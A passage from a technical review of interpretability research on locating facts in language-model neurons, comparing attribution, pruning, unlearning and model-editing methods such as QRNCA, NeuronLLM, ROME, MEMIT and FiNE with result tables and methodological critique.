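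Ruling this out would require repeating the prediction with random neurons or with the common neurons that the method discards. Chen and colleagues compare the prediction only with guessing and with the whole model. They describe the result as evidence that the neurons' activity reflects the model's reasoning to some extent, but the gradients may reflect only the model's final choice.

### Are there regions for each subject?

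Most of the selected neurons are in layers 15 to 18 of Llama-2-7B, with another group around layer 30. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model forms concepts from a subject in the middle layers and uses the top layers mainly to predict the next token. The group around layer 30 could also include the remaining option-letter neurons, since common neurons tend to be in the top layers.

The paper also includes maps with the 32 layers on one axis and the 11,008 neurons of each layer on the other. It reports distinct regions for the subjects, especially in layers 10 to 15, and a more scattered pattern for the languages. It compares these regions to areas of the human brain that specialize in different functions.

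The comparison works for layers but not for the other axis, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If we shuffled the columns of $W_U$ and $W_G$ and the rows of $W_D$ in the same way, the model would give the same answers, but the map would look different. Neighbouring neurons on the map are therefore no more related than distant ones.

The selected neurons in the middle layers are also hard to interpret individually. Their output vectors promote tokens such as "archivi" and "Einzeln", which have no visible connection to the subjects. The neurons may still be relevant, since later layers process what they add.

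### Comparing the letters with each other

Li and colleagues tested QRNCA's target score independently as part of their own method, NeuronLLM. If $s_o$ is the model's score for letter $o$ before the softmax and $c$ is the correct letter, their own target, the probability of $c$ among the four options, is

$$F_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}}$$

They call the score contrastive because it compares the correct option with the wrong ones. Its derivative with respect to a neuron's activation $a$ makes the comparison explicit:

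$$\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial a} = F_c\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a} - \sum_{o} F_o\,\frac{\partial s_o}{\partial a}\right)$$

The sum is the neuron's average effect on the four letters, weighted by their probabilities. A neuron gets a positive gradient only if it raises the correct letter by more than this average.

To check whether this makes a difference, they compared the neurons from both scores on 300 questions about the type of a named entity, such as person or place. Doubling the activations of the neurons selected with QRNCA's score raised the probability of the correct letter by 139% on average, but raised the wrong letters by 106%. With the contrastive score, the correct letter rose by 155% and the wrong ones fell by 23%. Zeroing the neurons selected with QRNCA's score lowered all four letters on 272 of the 300 questions. Shifting all the letters in the same direction would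 explain why such large changes in probability flip so few answers.

### Neurons that work against a task

QRNCA keeps only neurons with positive scores. Li and colleagues also use those with the most negative scores, which they call bad neurons, meaning only that they lower the score for a particular task. In one experiment on Llama-2-7B, an intervention that improved sentiment classification by 10.7% lowered accuracy on commonsense questions by 11.8%, and the intervention that improved performance on commonsense questions lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3%.

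To find the neurons for a task, they take five example questions in three orders each. For each example, they list the 5,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 5,000 with the lowest. They discard any neuron that appears on both kinds of list, add up the scores of the others, and keep the top and bottom 100. They zero good neurons and double bad ones to damage the model's performance, and do the opposite to improve it.

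Five questions is a small sample, and 15 prompts can't be divided evenly among the four answer letters, so some of the good and bad neurons may only make a particular letter more or less likely.

They compared NeuronLLM with other methods on four tasks: recognizing named entities, splitting sentences into phrases, classifying sentiment and answering commonsense questions. One of the competing scores comes from Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, and subtracts the average probability of the wrong options from that of the correct one. Each intervention used 100 neurons. The table shows the average relative change in accuracy, in percent:

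| Neurons selected by | Llama-2-7B, damage | Llama-2-7B, improve | Baichuan-2-7B, damage | Baichuan-2-7B, improve | Llama-2-13B, damage | Llama-2-13B, improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronLLM, good and bad | 51.4 | 16.7 | 54.2 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 9.2 |
| NeuronLLM, good only | 42.1 | 14.3 | 46.0 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 7.9 |
| Truth-neuron score | 34.6 | 8.9 | 16.3 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| QRNCA score | 30.3 | 6.8 | 18.7 | opposite | 4.0 | 5.9 |
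| Knowledge-neuron method | 12.8 | 6.0 | 23.7 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Activation | opposite | 0.0 | 0.4 | opposite | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance | opposite | 0.7 | opposite | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

"Opposite" means that accuracy moved in the wrong direction. On Llama-2-7B, the QRNCA score clearly beats activation, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' own results. But on Llama-2-13B it lowers accuracy by only 4.0%, and on two of the four tasks the attempt to lower accuracy raises it instead. It is also no better than the simpler knowledge-neuron method at damaging performance in either Baichuan-2-7B or Llama-2-13B.

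Of the four tasks, the commonsense questions are the closest to recalling knowledge. On these questions, zeroing 100 neurons selected with the QRNCA score did not lower Llama-2-7B's accuracy. NeuronLLM's intervention halved accuracy from 56% to about 28%, which is close to guessing. Zeroing 500 neurons selected with the QRNCA score lowered accuracy by 29.6%, but NeuronLLM lowered it by more with 25 neurons.

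Li and colleagues tried different mixtures of good and bad neurons for NeuronLLM and reported the best result for each task. This gave NeuronLLM an advantage unrelated to its score, because methods that select only good neurons had no mixture to choose. The row for good neurons alone is a fairer comparison, and it still shows a large improvement over the QRNCA score on all three models.

The test also leaves out much of what makes QRNCA different. Li and colleagues use QRNCA's target score but add up scores across examples in their own way. They look for neurons that matter throughout a task, while QRNCA's filters remove neurons that matter for many questions. The comparison is therefore good evidence against using the probability of a letter among all tokens, but it provides little evidence about the filters.

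When Li and colleagues targeted only neurons they had found for more than one task, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell by 38.5% on average. This suggests that the filters might discard neurons the model needs to answer a question, even if those neurons are irrelevant to the particular fact.

### Truth neurons and newer models

Li, Cao and colleagues applied a similar method to six models newer than Llama-2, which came out in 2023. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt models into repeating common falsehoods. Each question had one correct and one incorrect option. For each neuron, they computed integrated gradients for both options in 20 steps and subtracted the incorrect option's score from the correct option's score. Unlike QRNCA, their method included attention as well as the FFNs, and they used only questions that the model answered correctly.

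The truth-neuron method keeps neurons with high scores on at least 40% of the questions, while QRNCA discards neurons that appear in more than 30% of the clusters. The same neuron could therefore be a truth neuron under the first method and a common neuron under QRNCA. Each rule suits its method's purpose, since the first method is meant to find something that many correct answers share and QRNCA is meant to find something that sets one answer apart.

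To avoid selecting and testing neurons on the same data, they used one half of the questions to select candidates and the other half for a statistical test. They then set the remaining neurons to zero. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA in percent:

| Model | Unchanged | Random neurons zeroed | Truth neurons zeroed | Number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 35 |
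| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 114 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 655 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 37 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 181 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 75 |

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy. Four of the six models end up at about that level, and one of them, OLMo-2-7B, started barely above it. Zeroing the neurons may therefore have damaged the models' ability to choose between options rather than made them untruthful. Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest exception. Zeroing only 37 neurons brings its accuracy well below 50%, so it must often choose the false option.

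The effect also carried over to other questions in most cases. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 62.4% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 61.3% to 53.9% on MMLU. OLMo-2-7B lost only 1.4 points on TruthfulQA but fell from 50.8% to 28.1% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. This pattern fits a general difficulty with multiple choice better than a loss of truthfulness. The TriviaQA and MMLU tests did not include random neurons as a control.

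Li, Cao and colleagues also set the selection threshold by hand for each model. They found that a high threshold left too few neurons to make much difference, while a low one selected so many that the model stopped following instructions. The neuron counts in the table therefore partly reflect this choice.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, followed QRNCA in using the linear factor when they studied Llama-3-8B. To find neurons associated with nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, they computed integrated gradients for the next word in incomplete sentences. In each layer, they selected the neurons that most often scored highly for each word type, then used a statistical test to remove those that came up about equally often for all types.

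This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Disabling them changed the type of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. Adjectives changed most often, at 59.2%, and nouns least often, at 22.3%. Integrated gradients on the linear factor can therefore find influential neurons in a newer gated model, but the experiment tested grammar and didn't use QRNCA's inverse term or 30% cutoff.

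## Tests of whether the located neurons hold the knowledge

If zeroing a neuron makes the answer "Dublin" less likely, the neuron influences that answer but doesn't necessarily store the fact. Most of the evidence so far is of this kind, so it doesn't establish whether the located neurons store the knowledge.

To test whether a method finds where a model stores a fact, we need to know the true location, and nobody knows this for a model trained in the usual way. We can't use another attribution method to supply the location, because a high score would only mean that the two methods agree, as Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA*. One way around this is to decide in advance where the model has to store some new information.

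### Writing sentences into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, trained language models to memorize 156 sentences, each defining something that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had previously been trained only on older text. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of the FFN neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorized the whole sentence.

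Each localization method then gets the trained copy and the sentence, and names a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer. If $\Gamma$ is the set of neurons that the researchers trained and $\hat\Gamma$ is the set that the method names, the score is

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|\Gamma \cap \hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

They compared five methods:

- The activation method multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector and averages over the tokens.
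- Integrated gradients scales a whole layer up from zero, scores the neurons for the probability of each token separately, and averages.
- One-by-one ablation sets each neuron to zero in turn and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning, which makes models smaller by removing parts that they can do without.

Slimming gives every neuron a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, multiplies the neuron's activation by it, and adjusts all the numbers together to minimize

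$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(s_t \mid p, s_{<t};\, m) + \lambda\sum_i |m_i|$$

Here $p$ is the beginning of the text and $s_1, \dots, s_T$ are the tokens the model has to recite. The first term keeps the recitation accurate, and the second pushes every $m_i$ towards zero, so neurons that the recitation depends on should keep high values. Many $m_i$ end up well between 0 and 1, but a later test can only keep a neuron or remove it. Hard Concrete addresses this by sampling each $m_i$ during training from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. Both methods use gradients to search for a group of neurons rather than to score each one, much like Yan and colleagues' search.

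These are the recall scores, in percent, when the researchers had trained 0.1% of the neurons and each method named 0.1%:

| Method | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| One-by-one ablation | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
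| Activation | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Chance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every method does far better than chance. In GPT2-small, 0.1% of the neurons is about 37, and integrated gradients finds around 20 of them. This is direct evidence that a high attribution score can identify where training stored information. No ablation experiment could have shown this.

Chang and colleagues rank the pruning methods first, then one-by-one ablation and integrated gradients, and activation last. But for the Pythia models in this table, activation does better than integrated gradients. The gap grows when each method can select five times as many neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, activation then finds 59.5% of the trained neurons and integrated gradients finds 39.6%.

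The design of the test may favour activation here. The activation score includes the length of a neuron's output vector, and training changes only the output vectors of the chosen neurons. If training lengthens these vectors, the chosen neurons score higher regardless of what they contribute to the sentence. The gradient that trains an output vector is also proportional to the neuron's activation, so the chosen neurons that learn most may tend to be the active ones. Neither effect can fully explain the result, since activation did very badly in GPT2-small.

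The answer key is also imperfect because it counts every neuron the researchers trained as correct, even if the model ended up not needing it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these neurons may contribute nothing. They suspect that this matters less when they train fewer neurons, because the model then has to use a larger share of them. All five methods did score higher when they trained 0.1% of the neurons than when they trained 1%, although there were only a tenth as many to find.

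### Removing neurons from memorized text

A sentence that researchers force into a few random neurons may be stored in an unusual way, so Chang and colleagues built a second test from text that the models had memorized during their original training. For each Pythia model, they collected 505 passages, using the first 32 tokens as the prompt and the next 48 as the text to recite. For GPT2-XL, whose training data isn't public, they searched by hand and found 105 passages, including poems, speeches, software licences and the digits of pi.

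There is no answer key for these passages, so the test goes back to ablation, but with a control. The researchers set the selected neurons to zero in every layer except the lowest and count how many tokens of the passage the model still predicts correctly. Then they count the same for all the other memorized passages. If the neurons belong to one passage, only that passage should suffer. The table shows the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of the neurons:

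| Neurons selected by | GPT2-XL, target | GPT2-XL, others | Pythia-2.8B, target | Pythia-2.8B, others | Pythia-6.9B, target | Pythia-6.9B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 10.5 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 45.1 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| One-by-one ablation | 46.1 | 4.8 | 25.9 | 2.5 | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
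| Activation | 29.5 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 6.1 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The best-known result is the 57.7% of tokens that Pythia-6.9B forgets when Hard Concrete picks the neurons. With integrated gradients the figure is 32.3%.

Neurons chosen by activation and by integrated gradients have more similar effects on the target passage than in most of the earlier comparisons, but those chosen by activation damage the other passages more in all three models. Using the answer's probability, as integrated gradients does, therefore still helps to find neurons specific to that answer, even when it is 48 tokens long.

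Integrated gradients also looks more selective than Hard Concrete. In Pythia-6.9B, the target loses 6.6 points for every point that the other passages lose, compared with 3.9 for Hard Concrete. Part of this difference arises because integrated gradients erases less. When Hard Concrete removes only 0.1% of the neurons, the target loses 29.2 points and the others lose 3.8, which is about as selective as integrated gradients at 0.5%. In Pythia-2.8B, however, integrated gradients is still more selective at a similar level of forgetting, with the other passages losing 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

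One-by-one ablation is not the most effective method, even though the test is itself an ablation. In Pythia-2.8B, it erases less of the target than integrated gradients does. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing single neurons is a poor guide to the effect of removing many. They think the pruning methods do better because these methods evaluate many neurons at once.

The pruning methods also take far less computation than integrated gradients, which weakens one of the main arguments for gradient attribution. For one passage in Pythia-6.9B, Slimming took about 12 seconds, Hard Concrete one minute, integrated gradients 43 minutes and one-by-one ablation 8.5 hours. Integrated gradients was slow partly because its target score required a separate calculation for each token. With 20 steps, 32 layers and 48 tokens, it needed about 30,720 gradients per passage. Using the summed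 log probability as a single target would reduce this to 640, though it might select different neurons.

### How specific and how concentrated

The located groups are large. In GPT2-XL, 0.5% of the neurons in 47 layers is about 1,500, while Dai and colleagues reported around four per fact. Without the 1,500 neurons that Hard Concrete selects, the model still predicts about 42% of the target's tokens. It may predict some of these from the context, because the test always supplies the correct preceding words.

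The damage to other passages tends to fall on related ones. When Chang and colleagues removed the neurons for one mailing address in GPT2-XL, the model also forgot parts of other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected each other in the same way. The researchers leave open whether Hard Concrete fails to separate the neurons for related passages or the model uses the same neurons for them. If the neurons are shared, no method could find a set that belongs to one passage alone.

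Another test compared two ways of using integrated-gradient scores to remove about 300 neurons from GPT2-XL. Taking the top 0.1% from each of 47 layers erased much more of the target passage than taking all 300 from a single layer. The lowest layer was the only exception, but removing its neurons badly damaged the other passages too. This is evidence against a single storage layer, but the comparison favours spreading the removals across layers, because taking 300 neurons from one layer means going much further down its ranking, to neurons that matter less.

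Both tests use long sequences, which makes them more relevant to long answers than the usual single-word experiments, but they test recitation. Chang and colleagues distinguish memorizing a passage from knowing something, because a person or model that knows a fact can put it in different words. A model that recites the definition of the Gamma variant might still be unable to say which virus it is a variant of. The neurons behind the recitation could hold word order as much as content, so we can't tell from these results whether the same methods would find the knowledge behind an explanation of the Moon's phases.

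### Fixing the storage place during training

Boglioni and colleagues object that Chang and colleagues trained their chosen neurons on the new sentence alone, whereas a model normally learns a fact alongside much other text. They therefore continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text and 3.4 billion tokens about invented people.

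They used 1,200 such people, each with an email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence number, and divided them into six groups. Each group got its own 5% of the weights, chosen at random from all but the token embeddings, the normalization steps and the last two layers. When a passage was about someone in group 3, the program blocked the gradient everywhere except in that group's weights. On ordinary text, every weight could change. Afterwards the researchers trained the last two layers to answer questions, so they could check whether the models gave the correct email address when asked.

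The models memorized enough people for the tests while keeping most of their general abilities. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorized the data well enough to be usable. So the known location is large, with tens of millions of weights in the smaller model and hundreds of millions in the larger, scattered through the network.

The researchers then ran unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget certain data. With each method, they tried to remove the details of some people in three of the groups while keeping those of people in the other three, and checked which weights had changed. Their measure of localization precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set gets a higher change score than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that the scores separate the two sets perfectly.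 They scored the changes in several ways and reported the most favourable result for each method.

For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method was SimNPO, which trains the model directly against the answers it should forget. It reduced the share of correct tokens in those answers to 17.7% and left the answers it should keep at 100%. Yet its localization precision was only 0.515, meaning that it barely favoured the weights that store the answers. A method can therefore change a model's answers without locating where they are stored.

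For comparison, the researchers gave a simple unlearning method the correct set of weights and let it change only those. Its precision was 0.915, as expected, and only 1.6% of the tokens remained correct. They then trained all the models again on other people's data to see whether the forgotten addresses would come back. The method with the correct weights leaked the fewest addresses. For phone and licence numbers, though, SimNPO was equally resistant to leaking, so precise targeting wasn't always necessary.

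Among the unlearning methods in *LACUNA*, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and AlphaEdit builds on earlier causal-tracing results. But Boglioni and colleagues did not run a trace themselves or test integrated gradients, so the paper is not a test of causal tracing or gradient attribution.

The released models can't be used to test a neuron-level method. A neuron in a gated FFN with vectors of 4,096 numbers has 12,288 weights. If each group gets a random 5% of the weights, about 614 of a neuron's weights belong to any given group. Nearly every other neuron in those layers has about as many, so no neuron is a better answer than any other. The researchers also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized about equally well. A release based on those masks would allow a fair test of knowledge neurons with realistic training.

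If a model can learn the same facts in scattered weights or in whole neurons, depending on which kind of mask restricts its training, then the architecture doesn't force facts into particular neurons. Ordinary training, which has no such restriction, may still tend to put them there, but Boglioni and colleagues caution that memories may not be very localized in ordinary models.

### Facts or word patterns

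The remaining objections concern knowledge neurons in particular. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the methods for finding and editing facts to grammar, such as the rule that English requires "this book" but "these books". They located neurons for such patterns and changed the model's behaviour through them, much as others had done with capitals and birthplaces. Few people would describe a model that follows this rule as knowing a fact about the world.

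"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that FFN weights hold complex patterns, some readable as grammar and some as facts, but that these patterns are not knowledge. It calls the idea that facts sit in FFN neurons an oversimplification at best, and argues that explaining how models recall facts also requires looking at attention and how the layers work together.

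The experiment undermines the common argument that finding a handful of neurons for "Dublin" is evidence of a special store for facts. If a handful of neurons can also control "these", a neuron for "Dublin" might simply make that word likely after "capital" and "Ireland", just as another makes a plural noun likely after "these".

But the neurons for "Dublin" may still hold factual information. A model learns grammatical rules and stores them in its weights, as it does facts, so it isn't surprising that one method can find both. Niu and colleagues also test more than where knowledge is located. For instance, they ask whether an edited fact still holds when someone states it in reverse or replaces a word with a synonym. A model may fail such a test because its knowledge is shallow, rather than because the researchers looked in the wrong place.

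### Neurons that change with the question

If particular neurons store the capital of Ireland, a method should find the same ones whether someone asks "What is the capital of Ireland?" or "Which city is Ireland's seat of government?" Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished?* and found that for many facts, different wordings led to different neurons.

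They therefore propose replacing the assumption that each fact has its own neurons with query localization. On this account, the located neurons belong to the query rather than to the fact, and attention helps select which neurons the model uses for a given query. The older assumption would then be a special case that holds for facts whose neurons stay the same across wordings.

Dai and colleagues' filter across wordings removed neurons that depend on the query before they could be counted. So their results show that some facts have neurons in common across wordings and that those neurons matter, but not that they account for most of what the model does when it answers one particular question.

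A cut-off can also exaggerate the differences between wordings. Suppose a method selects every neuron that scores at least 20% as high as the top one. A neuron with 21% on one wording and 19% on another appears only in the first list. If ten neurons out of twenty are this close to the limit, the two lists could look quite different even though the scores are nearly identical. Correlating the full sets of scores would be a fairer comparison than counting the neurons that the lists share.

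Redundancy could produce real differences between the neurons located for different wordings of a question, even if the fact is always stored in the same places. If two groups of neurons can both supply "Dublin", one wording may activate the first group and another wording the second. The model would then store the fact in both groups but use only one at a time. Gradient attribution measures which neurons the model uses on one input, so it would locate a different group for each wording, and each result would be correct for that wording.

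The same check still has to be done for long answers. QRNCA uses three prompts per question, but the question itself is worded the same way in all three, so they don't test whether rewording it changes which neurons are located. The name "query-relevant neurons" fits the idea of query localization, since it doesn't imply that a reworded question would have the same neurons.

### When removing the neurons helps the answer

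*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied integrated gradients to the last layer of GPT-2 small on 20 factual prompts and selected the 20 highest-ranked of the layer's 3,072 neurons for each prompt. Zeroing these neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, although it should have lowered it if the neurons stored the facts. The probability rose for 17 prompts, by as much as 24.3 points, hardly changed for two, and fell by 2.1 points for one.

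Eight neurons also each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, even though the prompts had answers as unrelated as "Paris" and "Jupiter". On average, 7.3 of the top 20 belonged to a group of 27 neurons that Balogh had already identified by other means. He describes this group as a routing system that adjusts the prediction according to how predictable the text is, often by pushing it towards common words such as "the" and "in". On his account, attention has already supplied the fact before this layer, and removing the neurons lets the fact reach the model's prediction.

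Balogh concludes that integrated gradients measures how much a neuron influences an answer, not whether it stores the knowledge. He compares the neurons to highway signs, which affect where cars end up without containing the destinations. In a smaller experiment, he copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. In none of the five attempts did the model answer with the first country's capital.

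The evidence is thin because it comes from a preprint that used 20 prompts, one layer and one small model from 2019. Balogh lists the single model among the study's limitations and treats the copying experiment only as an illustration.

Balogh himself says the layer is unusual. He looked for the same routing structure in the other 11 layers and didn't find it. He also accepts earlier evidence that FFNs in the middle layers, where Meng and colleagues' traces pointed, promote correct answers. He leaves open whether the knowledge neurons in BERT, the model Dai and colleagues studied, store facts.

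The procedure also differs from the original one, because Balogh took a fixed number of neurons per prompt. In the preprint, he doesn't specify whether he ranked the scores by absolute value. If he did, the top 20 would include neurons with large negative scores, which the original method never selects. Zeroing those should raise the probability, so the rise would match what integrated gradients predicts. If all 20 scores were positive, the rise would be much harder to explain and would require strong interactions between the neurons.

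QRNCA's 30% cutoff would also have removed the eight recurring neurons, since each appears for at least 80% of the prompts. Balogh's result therefore supports using such a filter rather than rejecting attribution, but it doesn't show that the neurons left after filtering store anything.

The larger removal tests by Chang and colleagues suggest the opposite, since the models forgot much of the target passage without the neurons that integrated gradients had selected. The two results can both be right because these tests used memorized passages instead of short facts. Repeating Balogh's test layer by layer on a few hundred facts, and recording the sign of each score, would show whether the rise in probability is specific to the last layer.

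## What locating contributes to editing and unlearning

Locating neurons could help to change what a model says even if nobody can prove that those neurons store a fact. Locate-and-edit methods depend on locating to choose a component, then alter its weights so that the model gives a new answer.

### How ROME writes a fact into a matrix

Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) alongside their causal traces. It changes the second matrix of one FFN, treating that matrix as an associative memory. Let $k$ be the column vector of the layer's neuron activations, and let $W$ be this second matrix, which turns $k$ into the layer's output, $v = Wk$. ROME treats all of $k$ as one key and all of $v$ as one value, whereas Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key and value.

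To make a model say that Ireland's capital is Cork, ROME goes through three steps:

1. It runs the model on several short texts that end in "Ireland" and averages the activations at that token. This gives the key $k_*$.
2. It uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that would lead the model to answer "Cork" if the FFN produced it at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's general description of Ireland the same.
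3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while other keys produce nearly the same outputs as before.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, computed from activations on a large sample of ordinary text, records which neurons tend to be active and which are active together. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ reduces the fraction to $v_* - Wk_*$, which is added to $Wk_*$ to give exactly $v_*$.

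To see the role of $C$, suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 for "Ireland", but the first is also very active on other text and the second rarely is, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.01, 1), and the update puts 99% of the change into the second neuron's output vector. This has almost no effect on an input that activates only the first neuron. ROME therefore mostly changes the output vectors of neurons that are specific to the subject, although it never selects neurons explicitly.

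Causal tracing happens before any of this. Meng and colleagues used their average traces to justify editing an FFN, reading the key at the last subject token, and choosing a layer in the range where restoring states helped most. In GPT-J, the default is layer 6 for every fact.

### Many facts at once

Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to thousands of facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, or MEMIT. The columns of $K$ are now the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the desired outputs and the current ones. The update is

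$$\Delta = R\,K^\top\left(C_0 + KK^\top\right)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is a multiple of $C$ that sets how strongly to protect existing outputs. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force each new key to produce its exact target. For a single fact, the formula simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k)^\top}{1+s}, \qquad s = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$$

which is ROME's update with 1 added to the denominator. The output moves only a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to the target, and the more strongly $C_0$ protects other outputs, the smaller this fraction is.

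MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. With five layers, the edit to the first is meant to close a fifth of the gap, the edit to the second a quarter of what remains, and so on until the edit to the last is meant to close the rest. This makes each matrix change smaller, and choosing the single best layer matters less.

### Editing about twenty neurons

ROME changes every weight in a matrix, about 45 million in Llama-2-7B. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) present FiNE, which changes fewer than 100,000. They argue that causal tracing puts too much emphasis on the subject. For example, after ROME is used to edit the next host city of the Olympic Games, the model may also give the new city as the previous host. This makes sense because any prompt that mentions the Olympics can produce a key close to ROME's $k_*$.

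FiNE scores neuron $i$ for answer token $t$ by

$$c_{i,t} = a_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, $v_i$ is the neuron's output vector, and $u_t$ is the row of the output matrix for that token. The researchers contrast this with gradient attribution, but the two are closely related. If we ignore the final normalization, $u_t \cdot v_i$ is the derivative of the token's score with respect to the activation along the direct path to the output. FiNE's score is therefore gradient times activation without the effects that pass through later layers.

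For each answer token, FiNE selects the neurons with the highest scores, about 20 per fact. It leaves out the last few layers because changing them damages the model's fluency. It then uses gradient descent to learn a vector to add to each selected neuron's output vector. The vectors are trained to make the new answer more probable, with penalties for changing other predictions and for repeating the answer.

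The table gives percentages for a set of counterfactual edits. "Alias" is how often the model gives the new answer when the question uses another name for the subject, and "other facts" is how often its other answers about the subject stay the same. The knowledge neurons row comes from the version submitted for peer review, *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), which applied FiNE's editing step to neurons chosen by Dai and colleagues' gradient method.

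| Method | GPT-J, success | GPT-J, alias | GPT-J, other facts | Llama-2-7B, success | Llama-2-7B, alias | Llama-2-7B, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.2 | 74.1 | 37.4 | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 |
| ROME without localization | 96.2 | 68.6 | 49.1 | 96.8 | 70.2 | 62.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 98.0 | 76.2 | 45.0 |
| FiNE | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| FiNE with random neurons | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
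| FiNE with knowledge neurons | 66.6 | 48.2 | 76.8 | 84.6 | 77.1 | 59.4 |

FiNE disturbs other facts about the subject much less than ROME or MEMIT does. Precise localization explains little of this advantage, because editing random neurons in Llama-2-7B succeeds 98.9% of the time and still preserves 89.4% of the other answers. Most of the improvement must come from how FiNE edits, for example by changing so few weights. Choosing the right neurons helps more with aliases, where it raises accuracy by 16 points in Llama-2-7B and 30 in GPT-J.

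The neurons chosen by gradient attribution do worse than random ones on edit success in both models and in Llama-3-8B (61.9% against 100%). This is evidence against the idea that high attribution scores show where to edit. But the comparison isn't well controlled, because the knowledge-neuron method may select a different number of neurons, or neurons in the last layers, which FiNE avoids. In Llama-2-7B, the knowledge-neuron method's edits lowered fluency nearly as much as FiNE's edits did when FiNE could change those layers.

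The test of side effects also hardly measures whether an edit about one person affects other people, because fewer than 1% of its prompts change the subject. When Pan and colleagues edited the citizenship of the Indian actress Pooja Hegde, the top neurons promoted words such as "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "India". Changing those neurons might well alter answers about other Indian people.

In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) use neuron scores for edits that have to carry over to other questions. If an edit changes an athlete's sport from basketball to football, the model should also change its answer about the country where his sport originated. They find value neurons with Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability score, identify the query neurons that activate them, and edit the layers where these neurons matter most. On questions that depend on the edited fact, they report gains of 9.44% on GPT-J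 and 37.46% on Qwen3-8B over PMET, a method derived from MEMIT. Leaving out the query layers lowered performance by 16.51%, and leaving out the value layers by 40.45%. Attribution may therefore help find layers that a single-fact edit misses, even if it adds little when the only goal is to change one answer.

### Does a strong trace predict a good edit?

ROME works well on average in the layers where traces are strong on average. If tracing shows where to edit, the same pattern should hold for individual facts. A fact with a strong trace at layer 5, for example, should be easier to edit there than a fact whose trace peaks at layer 20. Hase and colleagues tested this on their 652 facts. They measured each fact's tracing effect at every layer, restoring five FFN layers at a time, then edited the fact at nine different layers and compared the editing results with the tracing effects.

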